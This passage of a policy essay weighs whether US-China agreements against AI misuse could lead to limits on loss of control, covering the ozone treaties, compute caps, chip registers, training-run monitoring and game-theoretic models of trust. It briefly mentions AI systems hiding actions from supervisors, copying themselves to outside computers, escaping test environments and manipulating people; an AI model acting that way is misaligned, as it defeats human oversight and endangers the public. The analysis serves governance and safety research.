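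According to Asia Society, nuclear and biological risks may be the easiest place for the United States and China to begin technical exchange, because neither government wants third parties to acquire such weapons. Cybersecurity is more sensitive, since Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing intellectual property. This is a problem for the view that misuse agreements are a stepping stone to limits on loss of control, because cybersecurity is the area where work on misuse leads most directly to work on loss of control.

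Other proposals disagree about whether the talks should widen. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and then "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on existing arrangements, such as the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. If they are right, widening an office's mandate could endanger the office.

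The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, emphasises regular contact. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) called for Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking". Such a habit would help in an emergency on any subject, so it doesn't depend on spillover from misuse agreements. The institute reported that when Kelly visited China in April to discuss loss of control, he presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for recognising its early signs. Talks that start with loss of control don't need to go through terrorism first.

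### Advice to keep the talks modest

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to remain a technical exchange. Before the May summit, they argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) that it should aim for a common understanding of AI rather than specific negotiated outcomes. In July they proposed that it cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find.

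Their agenda already includes part of the loss-of-control problem. They suggest that the two sides exchange alignment methods and techniques that "keep AI models within safe environments". They exclude bargaining and, following Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, want "parallel" action, in which each government adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard is sensible, whatever the other does. Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because neither president made his policy conditional on the other's.

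Parallel action could improve safety where a measure, such as properly isolating test environments, benefits the country that adopts it. It is much less likely to produce a compute cap, since Bessent has ruled out pausing while China continues.

MacCarthy and Schonander discuss two more ambitious positions. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the talks could set up a way to manage crises. The governments would define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and the use of models by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of the talks can achieve. Chris McGuire wants the talks to constrain AI development itself. He would keep export controls out of the talks and continue to tighten them, since he does not think that tightening them rules out cooperation on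 safety.

Opponents of limits take spillover seriously too. The R Street Institute urges American officials to make sure the talks with China "do not drift toward enforceable limits on AI". It points out that the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the battleship fleets of the major powers in 1922, and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. If enough people in Washington share this worry, officials will write narrow mandates before the first meeting to prevent drift, removing most of the ambiguity that Hoffmann thought necessary for spillover.

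### The ozone treaties

The protection of the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement without limits leading to one with limits. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March 1985, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). They had also discussed controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* explains that countries could not agree on specific measures, partly because some doubted the science and the available technology. The convention therefore contained no binding cuts. It committed its members to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and share information, including on CFC production, according to *Vienna Convention* from Turkey's Directorate of Climate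 Change.

Less than thirty months later, on 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze consumption of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels, and to cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Widener Law's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists four amendments by 1999. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate these CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

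The Vienna Convention gave the Montreal Protocol a legal framework, and only the convention's members may ratify the protocol, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes. The convention also kept delegates and scientists working together. But it entered into force only in 1988, after governments had adopted the protocol, so in 1987 it had no functioning institution whose mandate they could have widened. UNEP, which already existed, organised the negotiations.

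Two other developments probably mattered more. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The news alarmed the public and made delay harder to defend. But scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it had not influenced the negotiations. Its effect is clearer after 1987, when firmer evidence linked it to CFCs and governments moved from halving CFC consumption to ending it.

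The prospect of substitutes helps explain why governments could accept cuts before that evidence arrived. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, indicated that alternatives could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. American producers expected regulation at home anyway and preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. The convention probably made the protocol quicker to negotiate, but much of the willingness to accept cuts had other causes.

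Climate negotiators followed the same legal design with less success. They concluded a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets, in 1997. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs. The incidents of July 2026 may create some of the pressure for limits on loss of control that the ozone hole created for limits on CFCs. But AI resembles the climate case in that a company that has to stop building more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

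Another reason for caution is that Vienna and Montreal dealt with the same danger and the same chemicals, so the move from one to the other tightened cooperation on a single problem. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is a closer match for the move from misuse to loss of control. As EPA's *Ozone Layer Protection* explains, industries that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals had turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments then used the ozone treaty to phase those down as well.

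This is spillover much as Haas described it, because success at the original task created a new problem for the same body. It took 29 years, though, and refrigerants are far from what Hoffmann meant by high politics. The closest equivalent for a misuse body would be if governments deployed AI systems to catch AI-equipped attackers and then lost control of one.

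## Which misuse checks could also check frontier development

If an office that governments created to fight terrorists and criminals later took on loss of control, its staff would need to find out what AI developers were doing. Some methods for preventing misuse would help with that, and a later agreement could adopt them. Staff could not use the others to learn how a company trains its models. The table compares seven methods.

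| Check | What it shows | Whom it covers | Use for a loss-of-control limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | What a model can do | Developers, usually before release | Strong, if testers start earlier and also study how the model behaves |
| Identity checks on customers | Who is using a model or renting chips | Customers of AI and cloud companies | Only for developers that rent their chips |
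| Protection of model weights | How easily someone could steal a model | Developers | Some, because it also hinders a model from copying itself |
| Incident reports | Accidents and attacks that have already happened | Developers and victims | Some, depending on what developers must report |
| Screening of DNA orders | Who is ordering dangerous genetic sequences | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Almost none |
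| Registers of chips and data centres | Where computing power is and who owns it | Chip makers, sellers and data-centre owners | Strong, as the basis for a compute cap |
| Monitoring of training runs | How much computation a run uses, and for what | Developers | Direct, since a compute cap cannot work without it |

Only the last two rows deal with how developers build models, and a misuse agreement could easily leave both out. Governments can keep a model away from terrorists without knowing how much computation its developer used to build it.

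### Tests, model weights and incident reports

Testers who look for misuse risks give a model tasks such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. Checks on a loss-of-control limit could use the same staff, secure rooms and access to models. The testers would also have to test, for example, whether the model hides its actions from its supervisors and how much of the work of building its successor it can do. They would have to start before the developer used the model internally.

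Testing a rival country's models is harder than testing those of domestic companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes three difficulties. The rival might hand over a different model from the one it uses, either side might learn the other's secrets during the test, and the test might not measure the property that matters.

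A *trusted execution environment* would help with the first two. This is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps sensitive data hidden. The developer could use it to show that the model inside is the one it deploys. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a misuse agreement might require developers to protect them from theft. The same protection would hinder an AI system trying to copy itself to outside computers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that centre closely, since inspectors supervising a model need to know about every running copy. These security measures don't restrict what a developer trains.

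Strong security can also make it harder for governments to monitor each other. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers consider a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security at the leading projects would have to be "strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state actors, but weak enough" for rival governments to follow the projects' progress. If a misuse agreement made security stronger than that, governments could no longer follow rivals' progress this way and would need agreed inspections instead.

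Incident reports can cover unreleased models, as OpenAI's disclosure in July did. But a report comes only after an accident, and only if the developer notices the accident and admits it. A developer that exceeded a compute cap without an accident would have nothing to report.

### Checks on customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some governments want cloud companies to do the same for customers who rent large numbers of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included such a requirement for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

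Ansari also describes a proposal to use identity checks to monitor training. Cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid this by splitting the work among several cloud companies. Identity checks by AI companies would provide no information about training, because those companies sell access to finished models.

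Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks might also stop an attack of the kind Bengio fears, in which an AI system manipulates someone into making a virus, but they give governments no information about AI developers.

### Chip registers and MIRI's compute limits

The United States already has a reason to track AI chips because it restricts their export to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that American authorities, exporters or independent auditors could put into practice within about a year. Some confirm where chips are, some confirm who has them, and some confirm what the owners use them for.

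One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, though it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

They argue that using such methods for export controls would test the methods for later agreements on AI. But export controls are a measure that Washington uses against its rival, not one the two countries share. American export checks follow chips to foreign buyers, so they could help Washington monitor a data centre in Malaysia but would not help Beijing monitor one in Texas. A limit on loss of control would need registers that cover both countries and that both can verify.

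MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a register with monitoring of training. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The draft prohibits training runs above a "Strict Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP.

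Developers would need permission for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would submit their training code, their data and an estimate of the computation. They would then need "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC, physically present" at the site. An international technical body could halt a run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

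The draft measures chip clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, 989 trillion operations per second. Any cluster "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

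The cluster limit supports the training limits, because a developer that stayed just under the cluster limit could break the training limit only very slowly. According to MIRI, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The limits are strict by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. MIRI chose a low figure partly to leave a safety margin in case algorithms improve.

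### Training, internal use and government projects

Most misuse checks apply when a developer releases a model or sells access to it, because outsiders generally can't use it before then unless they steal it. Loss of control can begin much earlier, because an AI system in training or internal testing may already be able to run programs, reach the internet and help write the code for its successor. The July incidents happened during tests. A company that kept its most capable model for its own use might never have to submit it to a misuse check.

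An agreement aimed at non-state actors also leaves out some of the most important developers. The signatories would have little reason to apply it to their own military laboratories, intelligence agencies or national research projects, and they might well exempt companies doing classified work for them. They would also have to decide whether a state-owned AI company counts as a non-state actor.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a paper by MIRI researchers, rates the risks of misuse and loss of control separately for several futures. If the US government races to develop advanced AI in a national project, the paper rates the risk of loss of control as high but the risk of misuse as low, since a central project could enforce safeguards and keep its models from spreading. It rates both risks as high if private companies continue with little regulation, and both as low under an international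 halt.

The ratings are the judgments of researchers who favour a halt, but the underlying point doesn't depend on that preference. If the United States and China each moved frontier development into a guarded state facility, they could comply fully with a misuse agreement while racing each other to build systems that neither could control.

### Example: a training run without customers

Suppose that a company owns a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents and rents none of it out. It trains a model there for 90 days, and the chips run at half their theoretical speed. The total computation is

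10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 38 times MIRI's strict threshold, and the cluster is 625 times the size MIRI would allow outside a declared facility. The run would pass 10²² FLOP after 34 minutes and 10²⁴ after a little more than two days. The seven checks would give these results.

1. Tests for dangerous capabilities would reveal nothing during training. If the rules required tests only before release, and the company kept the model for itself, nobody outside would ever test it.
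2. Identity checks would reveal nothing, because there are no customers. Cloud companies' records would not help either. Ansari considers them usable now for monitoring but notes that they do not extend to a developer's own hardware.
3. An auditor who inspected the protection of the weights might learn that the company was training a large model. The auditor would have no reason to object if the security was good.
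4. Incident reports would reveal the run only if something went wrong and the company reported it.
5. Screening of DNA orders would reveal nothing.
6. A register would show the data centre and its owner but not what the chips were doing.
7. Monitoring of training runs would reveal the run. Under MIRI's draft, the company would have to report it in advance, and the inspectors would have to refuse permission.

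A government that relied on the first five checks would probably learn of the model only if the company announced it.

The result would be the same under most proposed caps, although not all of them would prohibit the run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which, including MIRI's, specify thresholds. Of the other three with thresholds, one would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would also forbid this run. The remaining two would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵.

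The register and the monitoring work only if governments know about the data centre. The one in the example would be fairly easy to find, since it would draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for identifying data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below. They conclude that governments could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but cannot rule out that deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 would go undetected.

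Much smaller sites could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about 23 days. A hundred would need about eight months, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of that size fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. Satellites could not enforce such a low cap on their own, so the draft treaty depends on tracking the chips.

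A higher cap would be easier to enforce. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in eight months would take about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be difficult to hide. But a higher cap would allow more powerful models, so governments would have to choose between a limit they could easily verify and one with a wider margin of safety.

Governments would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Very roughly, that is enough for a hundred data centres like the one in the example.

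### Which methods are ready

Governments could already use several methods that show where chips are. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors with access could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Avellar and Grunewald also describe on-site inspections as established and highly effective, but recommend saving them for high-risk cases because they take so much labour.

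Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the conspirators had shipped the real servers before inspectors arrived and replaced them with non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives against a list submitted in advance, and to make sure that the machines work. A state trying to hide a frontier project could prepare a much better deception.

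Methods that show what chips are doing are less ready. Ansari rates twenty hardware-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a meter inside the chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites estimates that developing the meter would take between 18 months and four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work began now, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

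MIRI is more optimistic. It estimates in a draft that technicians could retrofit existing chips with security mechanisms in one to two years, once the mechanisms exist, if governments were already tracking the chips. A chip register that began as an export control could therefore save several years if governments later wanted to check frontier development.

Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests on cooperative data centres. Ansari found no systematic study of what happens when operators disguise their work. Another approach is to rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. To do this, a rival government would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

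The simplest way to verify that chips are not training a prohibited model is to turn them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Until better methods exist, governments may therefore find a complete halt easier to verify than a cap that allows some training, even though they would give up much more under a halt.

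Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips as a possible middle way. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but a large training run across many groups would be inefficient. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

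None of the seven checks covers research into better algorithms. MIRI's draft estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, well below the strict threshold. MIRI would therefore restrict some research and rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to uncover violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that detailed work on such methods could also serve as a guide for evaders.

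### Joint checks by rival governments

There appears to be no public record of the United States and China carrying out any of these checks together. Under the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November, as The Straits Times reported, each government would test its own companies, and the incident channel lets each decide what to report. Joint tests have involved allies, as when the American and British AI safety institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024.

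Rivals have inspected each other in other fields. MIRI points out that inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons. But those inspectors were checking the two states' own arsenals, so START I resembles a loss-of-control limit more than a misuse agreement. Each government accepted inspections because it wanted proof that the other was reducing its weapons. A misuse agreement gives governments less reason to demand such proof from each other.

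The easiest joint misuse check would probably be a test of open-weight models. American and Chinese testers could download the same model, run the same tests and compare results, without either side revealing secrets or worrying that the other had substituted a weaker version. Most Chinese companies' models would qualify, and the testers would gain experience working together. Before they could test unreleased models, which matter most for loss of control, they would still have to find ways to protect secrets and confirm that each model was authentic.

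## What keeping a misuse agreement reveals about a rival

American and Chinese testers who examined open-weight models together would learn something about each other as well as about the models. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian of Peking University's School of International Studies bases much of the case for misuse agreements on this kind of learning. As first steps, Qi proposes that both governments adopt the same basic safeguards for AI models, that regulators and research institutes hold limited technical exchanges, and that unofficial delegations talk through imagined crises. Qi thinks this practice would, over time, produce "working-level trust, procedure, and even culture", which governments could hardly get from an ambitious agreement at the outset.

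An official can trust a counterpart to answer the telephone but doubt that the counterpart's government would keep a promise it had reason to break. A compute cap requires trust that the other government would keep such a promise, because each signatory could gain a lead by cheating. The temptation would be strong, since China and the United States both view AI as a key factor in the future balance of military power, according to *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026). The stepping-stone view can work through trust only if a misuse agreement shows each government how the other behaves when it could gain by cheating.

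### Trust as inference

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain that the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a probability. It is one state's estimate of the chance that another is trustworthy, meaning that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government that thinks this way should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let T stand for "the rival is trustworthy", U for "the rival is untrustworthy" and C for "the rival complied". In odds form, the rule is

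P(T | C) / P(U | C) = [P(T) / P(U)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | U)].

When a rival keeps a misuse agreement, the odds that it is trustworthy are multiplied by the probability that a trustworthy rival would comply, divided by the probability that an untrustworthy one would. If both were equally likely to comply, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose Washington puts the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at 0.3 when the two governments sign a misuse agreement. Suppose also that a trustworthy state complies with probability 0.95, because agencies make mistakes, and an untrustworthy state complies with probability 0.90, because it also wants to keep terrorists out of its power grid. Seeing Beijing comply then raises Washington's estimate only to about 0.31, because an untrustworthy state is almost as likely to comply as a trustworthy one.

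If an untrustworthy state would gain by breaking a promise, it might keep the promise with probability 0.3, while a trustworthy state might keep it with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 3, and compliance raises the estimated probability that the state is trustworthy from 0.3 to about 0.56. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Beijing could make the same calculation about Washington. The table adds two more cases.

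| What the other government observes | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if untrustworthy | Trust moves from 0.30 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps a promise that serves its own interest | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| The rival keeps a promise that it could gain by breaking | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Nobody detects a breach of the tempting promise, but half of all breaches escape notice | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
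| The rival breaks the promise that serves its own interest | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A government reveals little about itself by keeping a promise that serves its own interest, even if the promise does a lot of good. It would have to keep such a promise about twenty times to earn as much trust as it would by once keeping a promise it was tempted to break. Even that estimate assumes each time is independent evidence, which it isn't, because an untrustworthy state that blocks terrorists this year out of fear will do the same next year for the same reason.

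A misuse agreement is easy to keep and rarely breached, but a breach lowers trust much more than compliance raises it. Breaches are also easy to misread. If a terrorist group used a Chinese model to plan an attack, American officials would have to decide whether Beijing had been careless, unable to supervise its companies, or acting in bad faith. A misuse agreement could therefore damage trust even if the breach resulted only from incompetence.

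When cheating is hard to detect, a government learns much less from a rival appearing to keep a promise, even one that is tempting to break. Governments would face this problem with most of today's checks on training runs.

### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would not, because it would give up too much by doing so. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) builds a theory of reassurance on such acts. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. A leader who planned to expand into Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

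The game behind the theory has two rounds, and in each round both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a simple version from Yoder and Haynes, a player who cooperates while the other defects loses 1, and if both defect, both get 0. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are reversed. Neither player knows whether the other is benign or hostile. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so a larger α means more is at stake in the first round.

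Let *t* be the chance that the other player is benign. Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, and that in the second round benign players cooperate only with those who cooperated in the first. For this plan to hold, each type must prefer it to the alternative.

- A hostile player who defects at once expects 2α*t*. One who pretends to be benign expects α(2*t* − 1) in the first round, and then 2*t* from exploiting a deceived partner. Pretending doesn't pay if α is at least 2*t*.
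- A benign player who cooperates expects α(3*t* − 1) + 2*t*, and one who defects expects α*t*. If *t* is below one half, cooperating pays as long as α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

When *t* is 0.3, the first-round stakes must therefore be between 0.6 and 1.5 times the second-round stakes. Below that range, hostile players gain by behaving well and waiting for the bigger prize. Above it, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. When *t* is 0.1, the range runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. Some suitable level of stakes always exists, which is why Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first. But that level becomes harder to find as trust falls.

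Misuse agreements fall outside this range for a slightly different reason. The first round of Kydd's game is a scaled copy of the second, so a hostile player always gains something by defecting in it. A hostile government would often gain little or nothing by neglecting a misuse agreement, even though the agreement can prevent enormous harm.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected more than 8,000 observations. A computer paired the players and told each one their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and were paid for correct guesses.

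When the early stakes were lowest, benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative partner was quite likely to be hostile. At the highest stakes, they made almost 85 percent. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after middling early stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts, but the rate peaked at just over 40 percent, far below the prediction. When players started with low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 percent of the time, even at middling stakes. Many players were more suspicious than the evidence justified. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may reason better than students, in which case signals would work better between governments than in the laboratory.

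*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that states can reassure each other merely by keeping up a cooperative public narrative. Most earlier work dismissed such talk because a hostile state could imitate it without giving anything up. If a hostile state does have to sacrifice something to keep up the pretence, a long and friendly dialogue about terrorists would reveal more than the calculations above suggest. The US-China talks are not a clear example, since officials on both sides openly described AI as a contest throughout 2026.

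### Starting small

Qi's advice to begin with modest steps has support in economics, provided the stakes then grow. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They choose together how much is at stake, and each decides separately over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the best outcomes the stakes start low and grow, so good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first, and bad ones reveal themselves quickly.

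Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves when they have something to gain by cheating. In the summary of an earlier research project, Watson explains that a party with no interest in long-term cooperation "may be induced to cheat early on when the stakes are low". Watson's examples are treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals. A country that withdraws a few units first loses little if the other side cheats, but it does give the other side an opportunity to cheat. A misuse agreement gives an untrustworthy partner almost nothing to gain by cheating, so that partner will pass the test and move on to the next stage.

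Governments can also renegotiate as they go. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) finds that partners who can revise their plans together still start small, but take longer to distinguish cheats from reliable partners. This could matter for AI, where a government that needed many rounds to identify a cheat might do so too late.

*Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment on starting small, in which students played a game in pairs, twice with each partner. In each stage a player could keep a sum of money or give the partner three times as much. If both gave, both tripled their money, but a player who kept the sum while the partner gave got even more. The experimenters fixed the total at stake over the two stages and varied how much of it was at stake in the first stage.

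A computer set the split at random in five sessions from an earlier experiment. In three new sessions, the players proposed the split and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Each session had 22 players, who changed partners every game and played 20 games, or 40 in one of the new sessions.

Pairs earned most when about a third of the total came first and the rest second. Players learned this as they played. In the 20-game sessions, the share who preferred to start small rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. Unexpectedly, among games with a fairly even split, pairs in the later rounds earned about 19 percent more when a player had chosen the split than when the computer had, probably because a partner's proposal gave a clue to the partner's intentions. If governments reason in the same way, each can learn something from which agreement the other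 proposes first, as well as from whether the other keeps it.

Andreoni and colleagues also explain why the first stage shouldn't be too small. Shifting money to the second stage makes early cooperation safer, so more players cooperate, including those who plan to cheat later. Early cooperation then becomes a weaker predictor of later cooperation, while the reward for cheating in the second stage grows. In their game, the best first stage was worth about half as much as the second. The difference in stakes between a misuse agreement and a later compute cap would be far larger.

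A misuse agreement can still be informative, but only through the parts that require a government to give something up. If Beijing reported a model's escape from a test environment before any foreigner knew of it, American officials would learn something about Beijing's motives as well as the developer's controls. A Chinese limit on releasing the most dangerous open-weight models would also be informative, as would an American decision to let foreign testers examine an unreleased model. Washington also gave something up when it temporarily withdrew Anthropic's most capable models in the summer of 2026. That gave Beijing evidence that Washington would restrain an American company over a security risk, but almost none about whether Washington would keep a bargain with China.

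### Learning who can deliver

Supporters of small steps can reasonably reply that cooperation teaches governments much besides each other's motives. Hass and Chan write in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that work against misuse "does not require broad trust". Officials who carry it out learn whether the other side's experts are competent, which ministry can give orders to a company, how long a reply takes and whom to call at night. They can learn this even if the other side sacrifices nothing to cooperate, because neither government gains by pretending to be slow or hard to reach.

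The same rule can be used to infer competence, which a misuse agreement tests much better than it tests motive. A well-run ministry might be three times as likely as a disorganised one to answer an alert with accurate facts on the same day. One such answer would then raise the estimated probability that a ministry is well run from 0.3 to 0.56. A loss-of-control limit requires competence as well as good faith, because a government that wants to honour a compute cap still has to make its companies obey. If Beijing had shown that it could get every major Chinese developer to install safeguards, Washington would have one less reason to doubt that China would comply with a cap.

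The reply does not address the central worry, though, because excellent procedures would make a rival with bad intentions better at hiding a prohibited training run. Contacts also belong to particular officials and offices, and those who track terrorists may not be the ones who supervise frontier development. Qi also wants cooperation to remain compatible with each country's development needs, so the trust that governments build under that condition has never been tested by a restriction on development.

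### Graduated reciprocation

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way of building trust that relies less on signed agreements. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he suggested that one side in the Cold War announce a small conciliatory act, carry it out on schedule whether or not the other side had promised anything, and invite a response of the other side's choosing. It should make several such moves even if the rival did not respond, while keeping enough nuclear forces to deter an attack. If the rival responded, the next moves would be larger. If the rival took advantage, the first side would resist in proportion and then return to the plan. He called this method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

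The acts Osgood proposed are informative because the state making them gives something up before it knows whether it will get anything back. A misuse agreement doesn't require this, since each side gets what it wants at once. A government following Osgood could disclose an accident at one of its laboratories, or give notice of a large training run, and ask its rival to do something comparable.

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension in reciprocity between inducing cooperation now and building trust for later. If a government reliably rewards good behaviour, even a hostile rival has a reason to behave well, so good behaviour is no longer evidence of good intentions. Osgood's method is therefore most revealing in its early moves, before the rival knows that reciprocating will be rewarded.

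The usual example in its favour is Kennedy's 1963 halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which was followed within two months by a treaty banning them. The evidence from Gorbachev's time is more disputed. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half from August 1985, but the United States kept testing.

### The United States and Russia against nuclear terrorism

In June, China Daily (2026) quoted Teng, a Chinese expert who recommends the Cold War as a model for AI because Washington and Moscow cooperated on reducing nuclear risks while they competed. The closest match to a misuse agreement came after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia worked together to keep nuclear weapons and material away from thieves and terrorists.

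In December 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the US Congress and President George H. W. Bush created the programme later called Cooperative Threat Reduction. Its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, feared that a collapsing state would lose track of its weapons. The United States paid to transport and store warheads securely and to destroy missiles, bombers and submarines, and a related programme improved security at sites that held nuclear material. The work was among the most successful against misuse, and helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the Soviet weapons on their territory by the end of 1996.

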